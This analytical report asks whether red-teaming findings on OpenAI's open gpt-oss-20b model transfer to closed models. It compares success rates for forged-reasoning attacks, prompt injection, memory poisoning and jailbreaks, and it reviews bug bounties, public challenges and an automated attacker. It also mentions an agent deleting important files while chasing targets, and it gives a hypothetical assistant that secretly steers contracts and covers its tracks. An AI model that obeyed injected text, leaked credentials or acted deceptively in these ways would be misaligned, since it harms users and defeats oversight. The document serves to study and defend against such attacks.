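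If OpenAI found the attack independently, as it says, the contest deserves less credit for the defence in GPT-5.6, because the company would have trained against the attack without paying anybody $50,000. If OpenAI already knew about forged reasoning when it released gpt-oss-20b, it invited the public to look for unreported weaknesses without disclosing one it had found. Weedon made this complaint about the contest in general. If OpenAI learned of the attack only later, the complaint doesn't apply here, but Ye and Cui have a stronger claim to have been first.

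GPT-Red is rewarded when an attack works, so its training does not reward explaining why. Wallace and colleagues write that the defender mistakes the forged text for its own reasoning, but they infer this from its behaviour. Ye and colleagues used their role probes to look for this confusion inside the model.

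## Do weaknesses found in gpt-oss-20b also appear in OpenAI's closed models?

Some weaknesses found in gpt-oss-20b also appear in OpenAI's closed models. Forged reasoning worked on all four closed OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues tested, although the GPT-5 models gave harmful answers much less often than gpt-oss-20b did. An ordinary prompt injection worked on gpt-oss-20b about a quarter of the time and almost never on the closed models. An entrant with access only to gpt-oss-20b could not have known which of these two attacks would transfer.

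### Presence, severity and survival

A claim that a weakness transfers can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- presence: the weakness exists in the closed model
- severity: it is as serious there as in gpt-oss-20b
- survival: the attack still works with OpenAI's system-level safeguards in place

A researcher can show that a closed model has a weakness by sending it, say, 50 harmful requests with and without the attack. If the model refuses all 50 without the attack but answers 10 with it, the weakness is present. Ruling out the weakness is harder, because an attack copied from another model may fail over some detail in its wording. The researcher has to adapt the attack to the closed model before concluding much from a failure.

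To compare severity, the researcher has to give both models the same requests, the same grader and the same number of attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) illustrates how much the number of attempts matters. Its automated attacker, which revises its text after each failure, tried to get substantially harmful answers to 50 requests from each gpt-oss model. With 10 attempts per request it succeeded on 76% of them with gpt-oss-20b and 40% with gpt-oss-120b. With 100 attempts it succeeded on 100% and 90%. The larger model looks much safer against a hurried attacker and only slightly safer against a patient one. (gpt-oss-120b also graded the answers, including its own, which isn't ideal.)

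Severity also depends on how much harm each successful attack does. gpt-oss-20b gets many facts wrong, so attacks on a closed flagship model could succeed half as often and still do more harm if that model's answers are accurate.

Finding out whether an attack still works on the product that customers use requires testing it there, through an ordinary account. In a hypothetical case, an attack gets a harmful answer from the model 40% of the time and a classifier blocks 95% of those answers, so 2% of attempts succeed. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, but only an 18% chance if OpenAI closes the account after ten. A test of the model alone would measure the 40% rate but not the effect of the classifier or the account closure.

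OpenAI relies on layered safeguards. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it argues that severe harm in biology or cybersecurity requires a chain of successful steps, and says it has put barriers throughout the chain so that an attacker who completes one step still fails. This is OpenAI's description of its own design, and the argument doesn't cover harms that take only one step, such as leaking a password.

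### Forged reasoning on six OpenAI models

These are the success rates, model by model, in Ye and colleagues' chat test, where the attacker wanted answers to harmful requests, and their agent test, where the attacker wanted login credentials:

| Model | Chat: plain request | Chat: forged reasoning | Agent: ordinary injection | Agent: forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0–4% | Over 80% | 26% | 56–70% |
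| gpt-oss-120b | 0–4% | Over 80% | 0–2% | 56–70% |
| o4-mini | 0–4% | Over 80% | 0–2% | 56–70% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 0–4% | 17–52% | 0–2% | 56–70% |

The closed models clearly had the weakness too. Even the lowest GPT-5 rate in the chat test, 17%, amounts to about 53 harmful answers, compared with at most 13 when the team sent the requests without forged reasoning.

In the chat test, o4-mini was about as vulnerable as the gpt-oss models, but the GPT-5 models were much less vulnerable. With 313 requests, chance could plausibly move a rate by five or six points, far less than the gap between 52% and 80%.

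GPT-5's greater resistance is more likely due to its newer safety training than to poorer forgeries. The team could read gpt-oss-20b's raw chain of thought and imitate it closely, whereas the closed models hide theirs, so the forgeries aimed at GPT-5 may have been less accurate. But o4-mini also hides its chain of thought, and the forgeries still worked on it more than 80% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, and Ye and colleagues note that the GPT-5 series has additional safety mechanisms.

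In the agent test, the GPT-5 models had no such advantage. Forged reasoning succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time on all six models, and with 100 pages per model, much of that spread could be chance. GPT-5's extra mechanisms may have been aimed at a different problem. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful in themselves, and a model can learn to check its answers for them, whereas uploading a file looks like ordinary work and is harmful only because the user never asked for it. The severity of the same attack therefore transferred for unrequested actions but fell sharply for harmful instructions.

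There is less evidence on whether these attacks still work against the protections around a deployed model. Ye and colleagues reached the closed models through APIs, and OpenAI says the models it serves through its API have system-level protections. The harmful answers therefore got past whatever protections applied to those requests. The experiment did not measure what else a customer's product might add, or whether OpenAI would eventually have banned an account that sent hundreds of harmful requests. In the agent test, a company could also have blocked uploads to unknown servers, which would have kept the file from being sent even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

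The attack also worked, without modification, on three models from other developers, so it isn't specific to OpenAI's training. Ye and colleagues got harmful answers from GLM-4.6 92% of the time, from Kimi-K2-Instruct 84% of the time and from MiniMax-M2 74% of the time. This makes it less surprising that the weakness appeared in the closed OpenAI models. It also means that a contest on another company's open model could have revealed the weakness.

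### The injection that stayed with the small model

With the ordinary injection, a hidden command without any forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away login credentials a quarter of the time. That is a serious weakness, and a contest judge would have had good reason to accept it as a finding about gpt-oss-20b, but it would have been wrong to predict the same result for the closed models.

gpt-oss-120b helps to explain why. It had the same kind of safety training, yet it resisted the injection as well as the closed models did. Shared training therefore can't be the main cause, and the small model's size probably is. "Size" here covers more than the number of parameters, since OpenAI also used almost ten times less computing time to train gpt-oss-20b than gpt-oss-120b.

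The same comparison works for other findings. An entrant who discovers a weakness in gpt-oss-20b can test for it in gpt-oss-120b, which is also free to download and is hosted by several companies. If the weakness disappears, it probably came from the small model's limitations and is unlikely to affect a flagship model. If it persists, it more likely comes from methods that OpenAI also used for its closed models, so testing a closed model is worth the money.

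In OpenAI's hijacking test, attacks succeeded 36% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, 22% on gpt-oss-120b and 8% on o4-mini, a closed model. This pattern suggests that all three models share the weakness, but that it affects better models less often.

Chen and colleagues found with their rewording attack that a larger model isn't always safer. Some attacks depend on the model following a long or subtle text, and a model that fails to follow it may refuse or produce something useless. Weaknesses of this type could be worse in a flagship model.

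### Forged reasoning in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI later tested forged-reasoning attacks on two newer closed models. Wallace and colleagues report that such attacks from an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In their paper, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, so the success rates were 94.8% and 4.1%, close to the rounded figures.

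It would be easy to put these numbers next to those from the contest winners and conclude that OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-5, at 52% or less, and GPT-5.1, at 95%. The two experiments measured different things:

| | Ye and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | o4-mini and three GPT-5 models | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 |
| Attacker's goal | An answer to a harmful request | A breach of a rule in a higher-ranked message, such as a ban on a word |
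| Source of the attacks | A language model with no special training, one forgery per request | An attacker that had specialised in strong forged reasoning |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | High |
| Surroundings | API, no system message | OpenAI's production software |

The most important difference between the two tests is probably the source of the attacks. Ye and colleagues wrote one forgery for each request and never revised it. OpenAI took its test cases from an attacker that had already been trained to do this well, so a high success rate on an undefended model is largely a result of the test's design. The attacks also had different goals. A model may reliably refuse to help with weapons but still output a banned word, because only the weapons request triggers its training to refuse.

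The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 is more reliable, since both were tested on the same attacks under the same conditions. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and had not trained GPT-5.1 on anything comparable. The fall from 95% to 4% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists the kind of forged reasoning GPT-Red produces, but weaker evidence that it resists forgeries a different attacker might invent.

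GPT-5.1 was the defender in a public prompt-injection challenge in the last quarter of 2025, at least five weeks after Ye and Cui's entry reached the judges. A closed OpenAI model was therefore still highly vulnerable to a strong version of the attack after OpenAI had received a description of it. The finding was relevant to the closed models at the time, and anyone at OpenAI who had tried the entry's attack on the next flagship would have had reason to worry. OpenAI didn't necessarily ignore the entry, because the training of a model released in the autumn may be largely complete by late August.

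The low rate comes from METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, ten months after the contest deadline. Earlier releases had probably become more resistant during those months, since OpenAI had trained several of them on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

### The case for and against transfer

The best argument for transfer is that models with similar training tend to have similar faults. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b partly with the same methods as its closed models, so an error in those methods should affect all of them. *JailBound* (2026) offers some indirect support. Attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on average about 48% of the time against ten other Qwen models, 35% against four Llama models from Meta and 33% against three closed OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1. The attacks seem to have worked better on the other Qwen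 models because those models are related to Qwen2.5-14B, although they may just be easier to attack. The OpenAI result also shows that attacks can transfer from an open model to another developer's closed models.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the public challenge that included GPT-5.1, in which participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The researchers found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the scenarios and several families of models.

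But the same competition gives a reason to doubt that findings from gpt-oss-20b in particular apply to closed models. Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work widely, while attacks that beat vulnerable models mostly worked on other vulnerable models. This makes sense because even crude attacks can beat a vulnerable model, so beating one is weaker evidence that an attack is strong. gpt-oss-20b was the most vulnerable of Ye and colleagues' six models to ordinary injection. By this reasoning, an injection found on gpt-oss-20b may well fail on a closed flagship, even though one found on the flagship will probably work on gpt-oss-20b.

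Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on an open Qwen model and on none of the closed models. These can't be used to estimate how often attacks fail to transfer, because the researchers chose them from a larger set and left out every attack that did transfer. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is for unchanged attacks.

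The experiment with nine defender models by Wallace and colleagues also suggests that weaknesses may not carry over between models, since GPT-Red's attacks on one model did not always work on the others. GPT-Red's training had encouraged it to tailor its attacks to its target. The Kaggle contest similarly encouraged people to tailor theirs, because it rewarded new and reproducible failures in a single model. A quirk of gpt-oss-20b could score well for both novelty and reproducibility.

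When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT models that GPT-Red had not trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. An attack that works on a recent model usually works more easily on an older one. For the contest's findings to apply to closed models, weaknesses would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from a small model released in August 2025 to larger and newer ones. OpenAI keeps training its closed models while gpt-oss-20b stays the same, so they resemble it less with each release.

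### Close relatives can differ

Even models with nearly the same name can respond differently to one attack. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant a hostile instruction in an agent's long-term memory, where it waits for a later conversation. The researchers tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and then tried them unchanged on GPT-5. How well they transferred depended on the memory system:

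| How the agent remembers | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, a memory program | 85% | 0% |
| Retrieval of stored text | 80% | 70% |
| Past conversations kept in the prompt | 60% | 35% |
| Explicit memory | 15% | 5% |

The first two set-ups looked equally dangerous on gpt-oss-20b. On GPT-5, the Mem0 attack failed completely, while the other attack's success rate fell by only ten points. The researchers suspect that the Mem0 attack needs precise formatting and would work better if they tuned it on GPT-5, which they could not afford to do at that scale. GPT-5 may therefore still have the weakness.

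Newer models don't always resist attacks better than older ones. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tried one family of attacks on ten closed OpenAI models, with five harmful requests each. The attacks eventually broke GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on all five requests, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on three. They never broke GPT-5, GPT-5.2 or the other four models. The researchers call this resistance "absolute rather than statistical", which is too strong a claim for five requests. A model that the attacks could break on 40% of harmful requests would still resist all five about 8% of the time. Still, the mixed results suggest that a weakness found in one of OpenAI's closed models may not appear in another.

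GPT-5 also resisted attacks that had worked on its predecessor. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), six established jailbreak methods had success rates of 4% to 43% on GPT-4.1 and 0% on GPT-5. The researchers' own method succeeded on GPT-5 19% of the time, so the failure of the other six did not show that GPT-5 lacked the weakness. An earlier version of their method succeeded on GPT-5 only 2% of the time, although the two versions had similar success rates on GPT-4.1, at 47% and 44%. An attack's success rate on a weaker model can therefore be a poor guide to its success rate on a stronger one.

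### Which contest findings are likely to transfer?

The reported weaknesses differ in the access an attacker needs and in their likely cause. Some attacks need access that only a downloaded model gives, such as control over the Harmony markup or over how the software picks each token. OpenAI keeps that control over its closed models, so these attacks can't be used on them directly. The cause of a weakness may be shared training or small size. In most cases nobody has established which, so the table gives the more likely one.

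| Weakness | What the attacker needs | Likely cause | Expected in a closed flagship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | Text | Training methods common to many reasoning models | Yes in 2025; much less in GPT-5.6 |
| Rewording that makes harmful requests look harmless | Text | Shared safety training | Plausible; rate uncertain |
| Conflicting policies | Text | Shared safety training | Plausible; rate uncertain |
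| User overrides the system message | Text | Both | Yes, but less often |
| Ordinary injection from a web page | Text that the agent reads | Small size | Rarely |
| Harmony markers in a user's message | Control of the markup, or a host that does not filter it | The format | Unlikely |
| Endless reasoning loops | Nothing, but control of token choice makes them far more common | Small size | Unlikely |
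| Important files deleted | Nothing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dangerous errors in Hausa | Nothing | Small size and mostly English training text | Less often |

Most of the attacks in the table need only text, so the requirement for special access rules out fewer findings than one might expect, given that contestants could run the model on their own computers. The cause of a weakness matters more than the access it requires when judging whether closed models share it.

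Lin and colleagues found reasoning loops in gpt-oss-20b and suspected that its safety training caused them. Ye and colleagues tested six models, and only gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-nano, the smallest in their respective families, got stuck in loops. gpt-oss-120b had the same kind of safety training but did not get stuck. The loops therefore also appeared in a closed model, GPT-5-nano, but probably because it is small too.

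The Hausa errors also seem to result from the model's small size. OpenAI did not publish a score for Hausa, but it tested general knowledge in Yoruba, another West African language. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 50%, gpt-oss-120b 62%, o4-mini 71% and o3 78%. In Spanish, the same four models scored between 81% and 91%. gpt-oss-20b trailed the best model by nearly three times as much in Yoruba as in Spanish, so a closed flagship model would probably make fewer errors of the kind Inuwa-Dutse reported.

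It is harder to tell whether closed models would also delete the files. A more capable model might have checked more of the files before deleting any. But if gpt-oss-20b deleted them out of a habit of pursuing numerical targets, reinforcement learning could have produced the same habit in the closed models. Running the ten-file test on a closed model would take an afternoon and provide better evidence than further argument.

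Findings about agents are less certain to apply to closed models, because the product around the model changes too. Wicaksono and colleagues saw attack success rates vary widely even within one agent, so a rate measured in a sales assistant built on gpt-oss-20b can't simply be applied to a closed model in a web browser. The type of attack may still carry over, since false claims of authority worked both on gpt-oss-20b alone and on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office.

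### What a clean result on a small model is worth

When gpt-oss-20b passes a test, what we can conclude depends on whether the model was capable of the behavior that would count as failing.

In an invented example, an assistant spends six weeks planning a company's summer party, steers every contract to one caterer, and keeps its emails and accounts consistent so that nobody notices. To do this, a model has to hold a plan over many steps, predict what people will check and avoid contradicting itself. gpt-oss-20b would probably lose track of the plan within a day, so a test would find no hidden motive even if OpenAI's training methods tended to produce one.

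A little arithmetic makes the point. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 50% chance that the training methods produce this tendency. If a flagship with the tendency would reveal it in 80% of tests, then a clean result lowers the chance to about 17%. If gpt-oss-20b is so limited that it would reveal the tendency in only 5% of tests, a clean result lowers the chance to about 49%. The second test has taught the tester almost nothing. (A flagship might also be better at concealing the tendency, which would make its own clean result less reassuring than 17%.)

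This limitation applies mainly to deception, sabotage and hidden motivations, for which the published contest reports contained no measured cases. Readers might most want reassurance about the closed flagship models on these topics, but a 20-billion-parameter model can provide very little. A positive finding would be more informative, because if gpt-oss-20b deliberately sabotaged its user's work, a larger model with similar training would at least be able to do the same.

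Flagship models also raise problems that testers would rarely see in a small model. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated certain runs. This problem would not have arisen with a model that failed most of the long tasks.

Even when gpt-oss-20b is capable of a failure, it may fail less often than a closed model, so testing it can underestimate the closed model's failure rate. In OpenAI's realistic test conversations about threatening harassment, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers 18% of the time and the closed o4-mini 31% of the time. gpt-oss-20b also did better than o4-mini on hateful content and personal data.

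## How does it compare with testing the closed models directly?

OpenAI could have avoided the question of whether the findings transfer to closed models by holding its contest on a closed flagship model. It was already inviting outsiders to attack GPT-5. In *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge. Applications opened on 25 August 2025, the day before the Kaggle deadline.

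Two other public contests are useful comparisons. Late in 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran the indirect prompt injection challenge that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. In an indirect injection, the hostile text sits in something the agent reads, such as an email. In August 2024, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes that contest from the organisers' side. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the prize for the best single submission.

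| | gpt-oss-20b contest | GPT-5 bio bug bounty | Injection challenge | OLMo contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One open-weight model | GPT-5 with its moderation | 13 open and closed models, without outside filters | An open model plus a separate guard model |
| Access | Anyone, by download | Approved applicants | Anyone, through a website | Conference visitors, mostly through a web page |
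| Goal | Unreported weaknesses of any kind | One prompt that works on ten questions | A specified harmful action by an agent | A gap between the model and its documentation |
| Reward | Ten prizes of $50,000 | $25,000 for the first success | $40,000 in total | $7,400, mostly in awards of $50 or $500 |
| Participation | Over 600 entries | Not established | 464 people, 271,588 attempts | 495 people, 200 reports |
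| Publication | Entrants' own accounts; no official report found | None allowed | Paper and test software; most attacks withheld | Paper and public changes to the documentation |
| Observed yield | Total unknown; at least seven public accounts | Not established | 8,648 successful attacks | New jailbreaks and a flaw in handling legal questions |

The prize money works out at about $833 per Kaggle entry, $37 per OLMo report and $5 per successful injection. These figures are a poor guide to value for money because the units are so different. Rewording an injection takes a minute and can count as another success, whereas a Kaggle entry could contain five weaknesses, with code to reproduce each.

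### The GPT-5 bounty and its confidentiality terms

The GPT-5 bounty tested whether an attack could get past OpenAI's system-level safeguards, which no contest on a downloaded model can test. The winning prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts, and smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

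Applicants had to describe their track record and sign a non-disclosure agreement. It covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

OpenAI has run the bounty several times on different products:

- OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, with the same rewards and number of questions but no stated condition about moderation.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April 2026 with five questions. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, it covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming application.
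- In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the top reward to $50,000.

The confidentiality terms stayed in place throughout.

Halving the number of questions may have made the task much easier. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. OpenAI may have chosen harder questions to compensate, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

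When OpenAI doubled the reward, it didn't report how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. An unclaimed prize would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people had tried. Suppose that a jailbreak exists and each tester independently has a 5% chance of finding it. Twenty testers would all miss it 36% of the time, so their failure would be weak evidence of safety, whereas a hundred would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

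OpenAI has a good reason to keep the prompts secret, since a working one could help someone build a weapon. But it could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the number of prizes paid without helping an attacker much, and outsiders could use those figures to judge how severe the test was.

### The injection challenge tested closed models without their filters

In each of the injection challenge's 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, and the participant controlled one piece of text the agent was about to read. In one scenario, the user wanted to know about urgent emails, and the participant had to write a marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply to the user.

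Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks.

Most of the targets were closed models, but they differed somewhat from the products that customers use. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, and they ran most of the models with reasoning disabled. The challenge could therefore show that a closed model had a weakness, but not whether an attack would get past the finished product.

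It did produce good evidence about whether attacks that beat one model also work on others. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on vulnerable models.

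These results are the best argument that OpenAI should have held its contest on a flagship model, since one contest could have informed users of both the flagship and gpt-oss-20b. It applies mainly to injections, because nobody has run a similar replay for the other kinds of weakness that Kaggle entrants reported.

Participants in the injection challenge also used forged reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts compared with about 3.2% overall. It was among the more effective strategies against the OpenAI models, the Claude models and the open-weight models. A contest on closed models could therefore have found the best-documented weakness from the Kaggle competition. However, the participants may have already read about it, and the result comes mostly from models running without reasoning.

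Only the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen are public. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, while the government AI institutes in Britain and the United States received everything. Independent researchers can therefore repeat the method but can't examine most of the successful attacks, although the organisers offer to run their full benchmark on request.

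Even people with the data can't assume that each attack is reliable. The organisers tested each attack only once per model, and many failed when replayed on the model they had originally worked against.

### OLMo and the value of judges in the room

The DEF CON organisers wanted flaws, meaning systematic failures to behave as the model's documentation described, rather than single bad answers. OLMo's weights were public, but most participants worked through a web page that recorded every prompt and answer, so they could not run a prompt fifty times and submit only the five failures. The Kaggle judges had no equivalent check on teams that ran gpt-oss-20b on their own computers.

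Most participants began with jailbreaks. The judges introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for evidence of a general failure, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the $50 awards. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying for individual jailbreaks. One security engineer who had relied on them was annoyed by the change, then learned to demonstrate wider failures and earned $2,350 in total.

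The winner whose account CSET published asked OLMo, as a lawyer might, to summarise a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" that didn't exist. OLMo supplied a bill number and a confident summary. He first submitted eight prompts of this kind, and the judges asked for twenty. His final report showed that OLMo would invent laws and give legal advice that could be wrong. The organisers changed the model's documentation during the event to warn against this use.

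The judges themselves also found a fault in how OLMo was connected to WildGuard, a second model that was supposed to stop harmful exchanges. When WildGuard detected one, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. A person who downloaded OLMo by itself would never have encountered the fault. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the safety of the whole system.

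Two days of face-to-face argument produced better reports and an immediate correction, which the Kaggle entrants did not get, but the format would be hard to repeat on Kaggle's scale. The OLMo judges had 200 reports and sent most of them back at the first stage of review, while the Kaggle judges had over 600 entries and could not ask for twelve more prompts.

### What the open model bought, and what it cost

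Because the competition used an open model, researchers could study why attacks worked, as Ye and colleagues did with forged reasoning and Mogford did in challenging their explanation. Participants in the injection challenge could show that forged reasoning worked on GPT-5.1, but they could not look inside the model to find out why.

Because the model was open, entrants also didn't need OpenAI's approval to take part, and they could publish what they liked after the deadline. If the target had been GPT-5, OpenAI could have fixed a weakness before the judges tested it, and the judges might have mistaken a real finding for a false one.

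The main drawback of testing an open model was that the results were less relevant to closed ones. The contest gave no information about OpenAI's classifiers, its account bans or the software around its agents, and it would not have revealed a fault like the one between OLMo and WildGuard. It also left gpt-oss-20b as vulnerable as before, whereas spending half a million dollars on testing a closed product could have led to fixes for everyone who used it.

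Some outside testers get a better view of closed models than an ordinary customer or a Kaggle entrant. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one OpenAI flagship, some with the usual safeguards and some without. An early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, while versions with full safeguards refused every time. A customer would have seen only the refusals and had no reason to suspect a problem in the model itself.

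SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The assessment took 18 days and ended before the model's public release. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar arrangement in 2025. According to OpenAI, the institute attacked prototypes between May and August, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and testing resumed, sometimes on configurations built for the testing.

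This kind of access addresses many of the objections to both designs, and SecureBio's report shows that testers can publish results without publishing attacks. But OpenAI decides who gets access, and nobody else can rerun a test on a version that only OpenAI holds, so a contest on an open model is still the easiest of these arrangements for an outsider to check.

Public contests have also moved closer to real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists five further rounds of the injection challenge between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. Reflection and other developers are jointly funding the bounty. Such a bounty could test whether attacks still work against the finished product, which the 2025 challenge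 could not.

### Does automation replace the crowd?

OpenAI now also does this testing with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. It rebuilt the injection challenge on its own computers and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

In the original challenge, people broke even the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, in 35% of the scenarios, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share of the scenarios it faced. The 13% human figure is lower, either because OpenAI used a different set of scenarios or because the figure measures something other than the share in which at least one person succeeded. The second explanation seems more likely, because the GPT-Red paper describes the human result as an average attack success rate.

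If 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack, much of the gap could come from the number of tries. Someone with an independent 13% chance on each try would succeed at least once in 13 tries about 84% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others, so this doesn't show that people are as good as GPT-Red, but a fair comparison has to give both the same number of tries.

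The paper's other results support this reading. GPT-5.5, a general model not specially trained to attack, did about as well as the humans when it wrote its attacks without testing them. It did much better once it could test drafts on the defender and revise them. GPT-Red did better still when it could do the same, so its training helped too.

Scoring rules can also favour one side. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which human attackers had to make an agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks needed it to complete only the attacker's task. The researchers dropped the extra condition when reporting the human results, so that both were scored the same way.

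OpenAI ran the comparison with its own attacker, its own defender and a private copy of the challenge. Outsiders cannot repeat it because they do not have access to GPT-Red. It is still plausible that GPT-Red did better than the human attackers, because they shared $40,000 and divided their attention among 13 models, while GPT-Red had a very large training run and only one model to attack.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it never tries. The caveat matters because the injection challenge supplied the scenario, the harmful action and the place to put the text. Attackers only had to find words that worked, and a machine that can try thousands of drafts is well suited to that. The OLMo winner came up with his scenario about invented laws himself. He decided that legal advice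 was worth testing because he remembered a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT for research.

Automation weakens the case for crowdsourcing most when the organisers already know what failure they are looking for. The Kaggle contest asked entrants to choose which failures to look for, which is harder to automate. But most of its published entries concerned jailbreaks and forged reasoning, and an automated attacker could have found many of those.

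Even in the injection challenge, the benefit of a crowd came partly from a few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. For four of the templates, all the recorded attacks came from one participant, and that participant was different for each template. An organiser can't easily pick those four people in advance, which is a reason to let hundreds take part.

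In an earlier post about red-teaming, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Training GPT-Red against many defenders was meant to correct this, and its discovery of forged reasoning suggests that it partly worked.

Recorded human attacks quickly lose their value as a test of new models. When OpenAI replayed the injection challenge's human attacks on GPT-5.6, the model resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red could still write new attacks that worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of the stronger injections at about 3.8%. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success, though OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards. The dataset that OpenAI promised from the Kaggle contest would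 also have lost value for testing flagship models, but it would have stayed useful for testing gpt-oss-20b.

OpenAI still pays people to find flaws in its systems. It doubled its biology bounty six days before announcing GPT-Red, and said in the announcement that human and third-party testing would continue. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that it later raised its top reward for exceptional security flaws to nearly $172,000. That programme covers security flaws rather than the weaknesses in model behaviour that Kaggle entrants were looking for.
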